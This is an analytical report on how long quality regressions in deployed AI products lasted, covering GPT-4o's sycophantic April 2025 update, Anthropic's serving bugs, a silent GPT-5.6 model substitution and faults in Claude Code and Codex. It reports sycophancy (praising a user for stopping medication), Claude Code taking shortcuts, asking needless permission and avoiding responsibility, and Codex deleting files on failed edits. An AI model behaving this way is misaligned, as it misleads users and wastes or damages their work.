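OpenAI withdrew the new version within days, even though many users liked it, because of its most extreme replies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that a Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you". Anyone could see that something was wrong with that reply without comparing it to an earlier version's. By Sunday, people were sharing screenshots of such replies on X, and one post that Engadget reproduced called the model the "most misaligned" that anyone had released.

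Some users who posted examples had recognized the flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but this question was in effect one, and anyone who doubted the complaints could run their own by typing in a bad idea.

They would probably have got a similar result, because by Friday the update had reached everyone who used the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users' reports were therefore consistent, unlike those about Claude's misrouted requests. OpenAI also knew what it had changed and still had the previous version, so it could roll back without first working out which part of the training had caused the problem.

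### When the flattery began

OpenAI's timeline covers the April update, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, likewise blamed "a series of updates". The obvious candidate for an earlier start is the 27 March update. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that the updated model had just reached second place on LM Arena. That leaderboard is based on which answers users prefer, so a high ranking could not rule out flattery.

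Dated complaints also precede the April rollout. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces an 18 April post calling ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". By 21 April the complaints had prompted an article, which survives in a repost, Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025). A summary, Briefly's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone*, dates the start of the complaints to late March.

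Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users got the March version first and free users got it over the following weeks. Some people would therefore have first used it in April, which could explain the word "suddenly" on 18 April, three weeks after the update. A few of the early complaints could also have come from people in the A/B test of HH, but OpenAI has not published the dates of that test.

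According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails may have been early reports of the same symptom, although their senders were delighted. If some of them arrived before 27 March, the symptom began even earlier.

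The end date is uncertain too. On 28 April, OpenAI restored the late-March version, known internally as GG, which the Times counts among the sycophantic versions. So the rollback removed the cause of the extreme flattery but left a milder form. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers a few days later, after users objected. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 13 February 2026 as the date of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT.

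| What counts as the fault | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback begins, 28 April | About 4 days |
| The April update, including the rollback | 24 April 2025 | Rollback ends, 29 April | About 5 days |
| Both updates, if the rollback counts as the fix | 27 March 2025 | Rollback begins, 28 April | 32 days |
| Milder flattery in the default model | 27 March 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, August | More than 4 months |
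| Milder flattery in any available version | 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o's planned retirement, 13 February 2026 | Up to 323 days |

Four days is the best figure for the April regression, because that update had its own cause and OpenAI reversed it. The last row is an upper limit, because it includes the few days in August when GPT-4o was unavailable and because OpenAI may have made the model less sycophantic in the meantime.

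The milder flattery came from the same company and product, and it lasted at least a month by the shortest of these estimates. That fits the idea that fainter symptoms take longer to deal with, but OpenAI's not knowing about the problem explains only part of the delay. By the end of April OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic, and it restored GG anyway because going back to an older version would have lost the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

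## How long did serving faults that lowered answer quality last?

The longest-lasting of three bugs in the software that serves Anthropic's Claude took 30 days to fix. The bugs overlapped in late August 2025, and each made some answers worse while leaving others normal. Users complained that month, but Anthropic could not tell at first whether anything was wrong.

A year later, some ChatGPT subscribers discovered that a weaker model was answering requests they had sent to GPT-5.6. The fault lasted either about a week or more than six weeks, depending on which complaints it caused.

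### Short requests on the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. Anthropic does not explain in its postmortem why servers meant for long texts answered short requests badly.

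On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context machines, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% on 31 August. The fault had already run for 24 days before this change, and it lasted six more days until Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September.

How badly the misrouting affected users also depended on whether they got Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. On Bedrock, misrouting began on about 12 August and never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004% of requests, or four in a million. Sonnet 4 users on Vertex AI would therefore have had little reason to believe users of Anthropic's own service who said the model had got worse.

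The corrected routing reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September, 44 days after onset. (Anthropic dated the postmortem 17 September, so the Bedrock date was either a forecast or a later edit.)

### Stray characters

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A setting meant to make the software faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. The bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and could also produce obvious syntax errors in code, which a programmer might take for ordinary mistakes.

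The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's larger models, from 25 to 28 August. It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier Anthropic report that serving bugs had affected both Opus models for 56.5 hours. This was probably the same episode, since 56.5 hours from a start on 25 August would end on 27 or 28 August.

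If so, the stray characters lasted less than three days on Opus and about eight on Sonnet 4. The symptom was the same on both, so how noticeable it was can't explain the difference. Perhaps more Opus users encountered it, but Anthropic has published no figures on how many users encountered this bug.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This kind of test is easy to automate because a program can look for Thai letters in the answer to an English question without judging the answer's quality. Detecting an answer that is merely worse than it should be requires that judgment.

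### How the most probable token went missing

The third bug was in token sampling. The software uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks only from those. This prevents nonsense by excluding unlikely tokens.

To apply it, the software has to find the most probable tokens, which is slow because each model is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used a faster operation, approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens but may get some of the less likely ones wrong. These errors should be harmless because the model would rarely have picked those tokens. But under some conditions, the operation returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token.

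Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 96%, "the" 2%, and "a" and "Lyon" 1% each. If a fault removes "Paris", the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives "the" a 50% chance and "a" and "Lyon" 25% each. If it picks "the", the model may well continue with "city of Paris", and the reader will see only a slightly odd sentence.

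Anthropic exposed this bug while fixing another. In December 2024, it noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was zero. At that setting, the model should always pick the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into chip instructions, could convert some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree.

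For example, suppose one step computes the highest token probability as 0.4010 in 32-bit precision, and another step looks for tokens whose 16-bit copies of their probabilities reach that value. The nearest number that bf16 can represent is about 0.4004, so the software discards the most probable token.

On 26 August (the more detailed of the postmortem's two dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with this mismatch. Anthropic also removed the December workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. Nobody had realised that the workaround was also hiding the fault in approximate top-k.

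That fault was very hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that the chips process together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, perhaps partly because batch size usually depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. A user could easily have failed to show the problem to someone else.

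Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled that model back on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. They also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which they found had a much smaller speed penalty than it used to.

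### Where the dates disagree

Time zones could explain why Anthropic's status notice and its postmortem give dates for the top-k bug that differ by a day. The status page uses Universal Time, in which evening in California is already the next day. But Anthropic has not given the times of day, so the estimate of how long the bug lasted remains nine to eleven days.

The notice and the postmortem also differ on what happened to Sonnet 4. The notice lists only two issues, the misrouting and a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and does not mention stray characters. According to the postmortem, Sonnet 4 had the stray characters and may have had the top-k bug. Anthropic may have treated the two bugs as one in the notice because it had not yet fully distinguished them. The postmortem is more reliable because Anthropic wrote it later, after more investigation.

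On 9 September, the notice described both issues as resolved. This was wrong for people using Opus 3, and Anthropic added that model to the notice three days later.

The date of detection is vaguer. Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that it had opened its investigation "by late August", but in the notice of 9 September it wrote that it had opened an incident "last week", which would be the first week of September. These can both be true if engineers looked into the complaints for some days before declaring a formal incident. If "late August" means 21 to 31 August, Anthropic detected the misrouting 16 to 26 days after it began.

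| Fault | Model | Onset (2025) | Fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 August | Over by 28 August | 2 to 3 days |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Top-k bug | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 or 5 September | 9 to 11 days |
| Top-k bug | Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 days |

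The stray characters, the easiest symptom to recognise, ended soonest, and the misrouting lasted longest. We would expect that order if more noticeable symptoms are caught sooner, and all the bugs occurred at the same company. But the two later bugs were also easier to catch quickly because they began at about the time Anthropic started investigating. The misrouting had begun about three weeks earlier, when nobody was looking for it.

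### Why Anthropic was slow to notice

Anthropic normally checks a new deployment with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also test it by hand and release it to a small group first. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An evaluation that scores only the final answer will miss a wrong token if the model then corrects itself.

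This explains the stray characters and the top-k bug well, which damaged individual tokens, but it is less convincing for the misrouting, where the whole answer came from the wrong kind of server. In that case, it probably matters more where the tests ran. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gives the routing error as an example of what they should catch. Its earlier tests presumably bypassed the faulty routing or ran too rarely to catch it.

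The company also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. If a score usually moves by a point or two, an engineer has no reason to worry about a one-point drop.

The remaining evidence was user complaints. Different models had different bugs on different platforms at the same time, so the complaints did not point to any one cause, and to Anthropic the problem looked like random inconsistency. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to what people write to Claude, especially when users have not submitted the exchange as feedback. These rules protect users, but they leave engineers with very little to work with when someone complains on social media without sending in an example.

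Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Users noticed the fault within a day once it affected enough of their requests. Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change, because the change was ordinary. The company knew complaints had increased but still needed six days to find and fix the cause.

A rival's release may also have made the complaints harder to interpret. Willison pointed out that the bugs coincided with the launch of GPT-5, which he considered the first truly competitive alternative to Claude for writing code in over a year. People trying both models could compare them directly, but they might have decided that Claude had got worse when only the competition had improved.

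Some users accused Anthropic of deliberately serving worse answers to save money. The company denied this and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The bugs it describes fit that denial, since the misrouting was clearly an accident. Users who suspected a link to server load were not being unreasonable, though, because a change to how Anthropic distributed load did make answers worse.

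### A substitution that ChatGPT's interface did not show

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI also calls GPT-5.6 Sol, lets ChatGPT subscribers choose how much the model reasons before it answers, from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. In the summer of 2026, some subscribers began getting immediate, shallow answers from settings that should have been slow. One wrote on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, that the model spent no time thinking about a complex astrophysics problem and then made errors that a reasoning model never would.

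The evidence that a different model was answering came from data that ChatGPT's website receives with each answer but does not display, since a fast, bad answer alone does not prove a switch. Several subscribers saved this traffic from their browsers as HAR files. In these files, the field "model_slug" held the model they had selected, and "resolved_model_slug" apparently held the one that had answered. In a request that one subscriber logged on 23 August 2026 at 13:27 GMT, the selected model was GPT-5.6 in its thinking mode and the resolved model was GPT-5.5-mini. He saw no message about a usage limit or a fallback.

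ChatGPT's interface continued to show the selected model. A user in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that the label shown when hovering over an answer still read "5.6 Sol used". In an earlier thread, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user who had selected GPT-5.5 saw, by contrast, a label naming GPT-5.4 on every reply. OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed the earlier case.

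Users who suspected the fault could check a single answer for it by reading the hidden field in their network logs. The fault was no easier for other users to see. A similar field would not have helped Claude's users in 2025, because their misrouted requests presumably still went to Sonnet 4, only on the wrong servers, so the field would have shown the correct model name.

The evidence is limited. One subscriber asked OpenAI on the forum what "resolved_model_slug" represents, but the thread contains no answer. Some people instead asked the model its name, which is poor evidence because models often get it wrong. In an earlier part of the thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, another user gave the same difficult prompt to all five settings and had the answers ranked without labels. Extra High came first and Pro came last, below Instant. The result fits the logs, but one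 prompt can't establish much.

*August 26 Update*, a forum post by a Pro subscriber, paraphrases OpenAI as confirming that a regression had unintentionally moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini, and that it had fixed the problem. (A turn is one message and its answer.) A post in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* gives the same figure, but the two posts are so similar that the same person probably wrote both. Neither post quotes OpenAI directly or says when the problem began. A reply in the thread on the routing mismatch says that the team had deployed a fix that helped some users, which supports the account of a fix but not the 3% figure.

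### A week or six weeks

The end of the fault is easier to date than its start. The subscriber who posted on 26 August refers to an "August 25 fix". The subscriber who had logged the request on 23 August last saw the problem at about 13:00 Shanghai time on 26 August, and found the routing back to normal at about 17:30. In California, those times were about 10 p.m. on 25 August and 2:30 a.m. on 26 August, so the two accounts agree if the fix took a few hours to reach everyone.

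Several users date the onset to 19 or 20 August. One noticed the substitution on the weekend of 22 August but thought he might have missed it for the two days before. Going by these dates, the regression lasted five to seven days.

Other complaints go back much further. A subscriber in the thread on the Pro model wrote that his requests had gone to GPT-5.5-mini since GPT-5.6 came out, and that he had first contacted OpenAI support on 10 July. Others posted logs showing the same mismatch before the end of that month. If the same fault affected them all, it lasted at least 46 days.

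Some of the downgrades may have been deliberate. After the fix, someone apparently writing for OpenAI closed the thread by explaining that the company sometimes limits access to certain models because of "account activity", even for paying subscribers, and would not give details of its checks. OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* also lists possible violations of its terms among the reasons for a limit, and says that users "may" receive a notification. One subscriber was downgraded without notice for four days before a banner warned of suspicious activity on his account.

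The pattern of the July complaints fits deliberate limits better than a random fault. If every turn had the same independent 3% chance of going to the smaller model, three substitutions in a row would happen only about once in 37,000 attempts (0.03³). Yet some people reported getting the smaller model almost every time. One found that all three of his accounts had the problem, while a friend's account worked normally on the same device for five days, which suggests the cause was tied to the accounts. But a routing bug could also have affected only particular accounts, much as Anthropic's routing kept sending some users to the wrong server.

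The best estimate is therefore that the regression OpenAI reportedly confirmed lasted five to seven days, though the evidence for when it began comes entirely from users' memories and logs. The subscriber who relayed the confirmation noted that OpenAI had also acknowledged elevated errors in ChatGPT's thinking mode on 20 August. He and others continued to report missing files and unfinished work after the routing fix, including long tasks that stopped after about 26 minutes, so anyone judging only by the quality of the answers could have concluded that OpenAI had fixed nothing.

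OpenAI's support staff had seen some of the evidence long before August. The subscriber who first wrote on 10 July said that twice an agent asked for a screen recording, promised to pass it to the technical team, and did not reply again. If his accounts had the bug, OpenAI had a report of it more than six weeks before the fix. If the company was restricting him on purpose, his complaint shows another way support staff can miss a real report, because a customer with a routing bug would have sent in the same logs as a customer under a silent restriction.

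## How long did faulty changes to coding assistants last?

A coding assistant can get worse while the model and servers behind it work normally. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three harmful changes to Claude Code and reversed them after 34, 15 and 4 days. A fault in OpenAI's assistant, Codex, lasted about 100 days, and OpenAI missed it during a week-long search for problems.

These assistants work in a loop. The model reads files, edits them and runs programs through tools that the harness provides, and it writes out its reasoning between steps. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a small change to the harness can spoil a lot of work. Anthropic gives these dates for the Claude Code changes:

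| Change to Claude Code | Onset (2026) | Fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on reply length | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

### A default that Anthropic chose to lower

When Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons. More reasoning usually produces better work, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen.

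In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the rollout in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread from 6 April. He dated it to 3 March, a day earlier than the postmortem does, and wrote that Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog that let them opt out. The postmortem also mentions the dialog, and users could easily have objected if it had never appeared on their screens. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the episode, is therefore probably wrong to claim that Anthropic did not tell users.

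When users complained, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. They may have been content with it or ignored the notices.

On 6 April, Cherny was still calling medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users and offered only to test high effort for business customers. Anthropic reversed the change the next day. It apparently accepted only then that the change had done harm, so detection and fix came at almost the same time. The 34 days therefore measure how long Anthropic took to reverse a decision rather than to find a hidden bug, since it knew from the start that medium effort reduced quality somewhat and learned soon afterwards that users minded.

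Some subscribers may have waited longer. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a return to high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use an API key or a cloud platform, but it does not mention individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. By 23 April, when Anthropic published its postmortem, all users had high effort or above by default. The lower default therefore lasted between 34 and 50 days for Pro and Max subscribers.

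### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

Whenever a programmer sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again, normally including the model's earlier reasoning. To avoid the expense of processing all of it each time, Anthropic keeps the processed text in a temporary store, or cache. If the programmer leaves for more than an hour, the cache expires and the model has to process everything again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which someone returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use a significant part of their allowance on one message.

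On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning when a user came back after an hour or more. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

Claude could still see what it had done, but not its reasons. For example, it might work out in the morning that an odd-looking line of code prevented a crash and leave it alone, then delete it after lunch, thinking it was a mistake. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

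The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cache helps only if the new request begins with the same text as the old one, and each deletion altered that text. Claude Code therefore kept reprocessing long conversations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It caused problems only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and few automated tests include a pause that long. Staff were also using a different version from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

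Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The bug involved how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer who saw only one repository would have had trouble spotting it.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, are normal for some people. Willison had 11 open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones.

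Unlike the misrouting of Claude requests in 2025, this bug began when Anthropic was already investigating complaints. The investigation had started in early March, about three weeks earlier, but the company still needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Complaints about the lower default probably obscured the new problem, because people were already saying that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

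### A limit that passed weeks of tests

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write at length. According to Anthropic, this made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. The company therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail.

Anthropic does not explain how the limit made the code worse, but its comment about hard problems suggests a reason. Between tool calls, a model can write down what it has found and what it still has to check, and 25 words leave little room for that. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ similarly argued that a model told not to narrate can miss a mismatch between its work and the source material.

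The limit passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions. Anthropic found the 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it ran broader evaluations while investigating the other complaints. If only one evaluation in a broad set showed a drop, a narrower set could easily have left out the kind of task the limit affected.

The engineers also chose a suitable method: they removed single lines from the full prompt, which shows the effect of each line alongside the others. Anthropic blames the limit "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing that line by itself might have found nothing.

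This was the fastest fix of the three, even though the symptom was faint enough to go unnoticed in weeks of testing. Anthropic caught it after four days because an investigation was already under way. Without that investigation, the limit might have stayed in place much longer.

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found verbosity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had reverted the change. But the phrases he quoted, such as "short and concise", are not in the line Anthropic published, so he may have found other instructions that the company never promised to remove.

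### One team's logs and an earlier date

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page (issue 42796). In the title, she wrote that Claude Code had been unusable for complex engineering since the February updates (quoted in *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, 2026). She also wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences (quoted in TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, 2026).

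The complaint was based on an analysis of 6,852 session files from January to March, containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. All the sessions came from work on a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, the analysis dated the decline to mid-February, more than two weeks before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes.

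In the good period, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made. This later fell to 2.0, and about a third of the edits were to files it had not read. Its use of the word "simplest" also rose by 642%, and users in the Hacker News thread associated phrases like "simplest fix" with bad shortcuts. The team had a script that detected when Claude stopped early, asked for needless permission or avoided responsibility for problems. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before that date.

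Counts like these are better evidence than an impression that Claude has become stupid, because a program can recompute them from the logs. But the script's zero before 8 March is informative only if the team was already running the script, and the team's work may also have changed. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the team had more than 50 agents running at once, and suggested that the agents had produced code too tangled for any model to maintain. The analysis also found that API requests rose 80-fold for about the same human effort. *Thinking Depth Regression* attributes the extra cost to endless corrections, but running more agents would also have produced more requests.

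The analysis went too far in accusing Anthropic of secretly cutting the model's reasoning by 67% and then hiding the evidence. Anthropic had begun to hide reasoning from the interface, which also removed it from the logs saved on users' computers. Cherny explained that the model still reasoned, so missing reasoning in a log doesn't show that it reasoned less. But the hiding can't explain the whole decline, because it began only on 5 March, according to the blog post.

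Cherny offered another possible cause, adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. It lets the model decide on each turn how long to reason instead of working within a fixed budget. He later examined five sessions from a user who had already set effort to high, so the lower default could not have caused the errors in them. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for an API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

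A programmer in the Hacker News thread had also used high effort throughout and noticed a decline. He wrote that when he turned adaptive thinking off, performance returned to roughly its pre-March level, although he used tokens 40% faster. His account is one person's impression, but it agrees with what Cherny found in the five sessions. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes in its postmortem.

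Anthropic's records can show when the three changes started and ended, but they can't rule out other faults. The logs can show that Claude behaved differently on one team's project from mid-February, but they aren't enough to determine whether the cause was adaptive thinking, some other difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, or the team's own way of working. The best estimate of when the confirmed faults began is still 4 March. If adaptive thinking was a fourth fault, it began 23 days earlier, and Anthropic has given no date for a fix.

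Several other users in the Hacker News thread had noticed no decline, and one suggested that making Claude research and plan before editing had protected his team. Another commenter cited an independent tracker that showed no problem with Claude Code. But a tracker that runs benchmark tasks one after another would probably miss a bug that appears only after an hour's break.

Some users thought another change had made Opus 4.6 worse. According to the changelog, Anthropic gave it a context window of one million tokens by default on several plans on 13 March. Few users could check for a decline against old sessions, because Claude Code normally deletes session logs after a few weeks. One programmer who still had his logs found that he had sworn about twice as often per message in the latest week as in the previous three. He wrote that either the model or his patience had degraded.

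### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints that Codex was getting worse increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its own use or its main product metrics, but in late October it assigned some of its best engineers to look for one. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads Codex, published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The engineers found several small problems and no single large one.

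During its search, OpenAI moved all its staff onto the same setup as the public. Anthropic also did this in part after its own investigation. OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, so that fewer things could differ between users. A better feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as software version, hardware and time of day.

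This work showed that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. Compaction may have contributed more. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used the feature, so Codex could get worse for many people without a new bug.

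Some problems came from the model's behavior. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which could lose work if something interrupted the process halfway.

One bug made the model change languages in the middle of an answer. For example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. The cause was a fault in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The fault gave the model sequences of tokens unlike those in its training data. Like the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, the symptom was obvious but rare, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI doesn't say when the bug began, so its duration is unknown. On 31 October, the fix was still days from reaching everyone.

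OpenAI also ruled out several possible causes. In its evaluations, it found no harm from web search or from two months of prompt changes, and it found equal performance across every version of the Codex command-line program since 0.40.

### A slowdown that the search missed

One of those versions did contain a serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) traced it to a security measure that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025 and released the next day in version 0.43.0. At startup, Codex began deleting certain environment variables, settings that tell programs where to find shared software libraries. Programs that Codex then launched sometimes could not find the fast libraries on the user's machine, so they used slower ones or ran their calculations on the main processor instead of the graphics chip, usually without an error message.

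In Fitch's test, one mathematical task took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long with the fault. He also claims that programs using graphics chips slowed down by 100 to 300 times, but he gives no timings for them.

The project's own records support the main points. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanks Fitch for his investigation and describes slowdowns of "10x+". In the note accompanying its fix, OpenAI gives the same cause and explains that it had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known threat. Fitch dates his report to 8 January 2026 and the fix to 9 January. The fault lasted 100 days from the first affected release.

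OpenAI's October evaluations compared versions from before and after the fault and found no difference. Presumably the test tasks, like most users' work, did not need the libraries that Codex could no longer find. Many of OpenAI's developers may not have seen the fault because the measure was switched off in debug builds, the versions that programmers use to look for bugs. If staff had moved to the public version, only those whose computers were set up in the vulnerable way could have seen it. OpenAI's latency figures had improved, but they would not have shown the slowdown if they measured only its own servers, since the slow programs ran on users' machines.

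The October investigation may have found a sign of the fault. Users had complained that tasks were taking too long, and in a few sessions engineers saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI attributed this to the model's persistence. A program running at a tenth of its normal speed would produce the same pattern, though nobody has shown that this happened in those sessions.

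Fitch's page partly advertises his skills, and he probably exaggerates OpenAI's earlier failure. He writes that a specialised team investigated for weeks, but Tibo describes about one week of dedicated work on Codex's problems in general. Fitch also may not have been the first to report the symptom. OpenAI's note on the fix also cites issue 8472, which must predate Fitch's issue 8945 because GitHub numbers issues in order. OpenAI may therefore have had a useful report before 8 January. OpenAI took a day to fix the fault once Fitch had explained the cause.

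### Two bugs in May 2026

Codex users again reported poor results in May 2026, this time with GPT-5.5. Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's status log, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), shows that the company was investigating by 16:11 UTC on 15 May. OpenAI applied a mitigation just over eight hours later and declared the incident resolved at 00:15 on 17 May, 32 hours after the first entry.

At first OpenAI was not sure that anything was wrong. On 15 May, Sottiaux wrote that the team had found nothing conclusive and that systems were healthy. Altman (2026) praised the team for taking users' reports of problems seriously, even when it turns out that users have just grown used to the product and want more.

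The next day, Sottiaux announced that the team had found and fixed two issues. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "could explain" a decline over the previous 48 hours or so. That would put the onset at about 14 May, detection roughly a day later, and the fix about two days after onset. The permanent team that OpenAI set up after its autumn search may have helped. But OpenAI published no postmortem and did not say what the two bugs were, so outsiders can't check whether they caused the decline or when they began.

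## Does the visibility of the symptom explain the difference?

Visibility explains part of the difference. Faults that users could recognise from one response had a median duration of at most about four days, compared with 16 days for less visible faults. But some less visible faults ended within days and one obvious fault lasted eight days, which suggests that other factors also affected duration.

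The table lists the faults in deployed products. In the class column, "one" means the symptom is obvious in one response and "many" means it is apparent only across many responses. If a fault affected several models, its duration runs until the developer removed it from the last one. Dates are "good" if the developer published both the onset and the fix, "fair" if one of the two is ambiguous, and "poor" if they come from users, the press or a rough estimate.

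| Fault | Class | Exposure | Onset | Detection or acknowledgement | Fix | Duration | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes nonsense | One | Unknown | 20 Feb 2024 | Within 4 to 7 hours | 20 or 21 Feb | 8 to 24 hours | Fair |
| Grok brings up South Africa unprompted | One | Unknown | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Same day | Under 21 hours | Fair |
| Grok posts antisemitic remarks | One | Unknown | 7 July 2025 | Within 16 hours | 8 to 12 July | 16 hours to just over 4 days | Fair |
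| Grok writes gibberish | One | Probably small | 17 to 19 Aug 2026 | Unknown | 21 to 24 Aug | 2 to 7 days | Poor |
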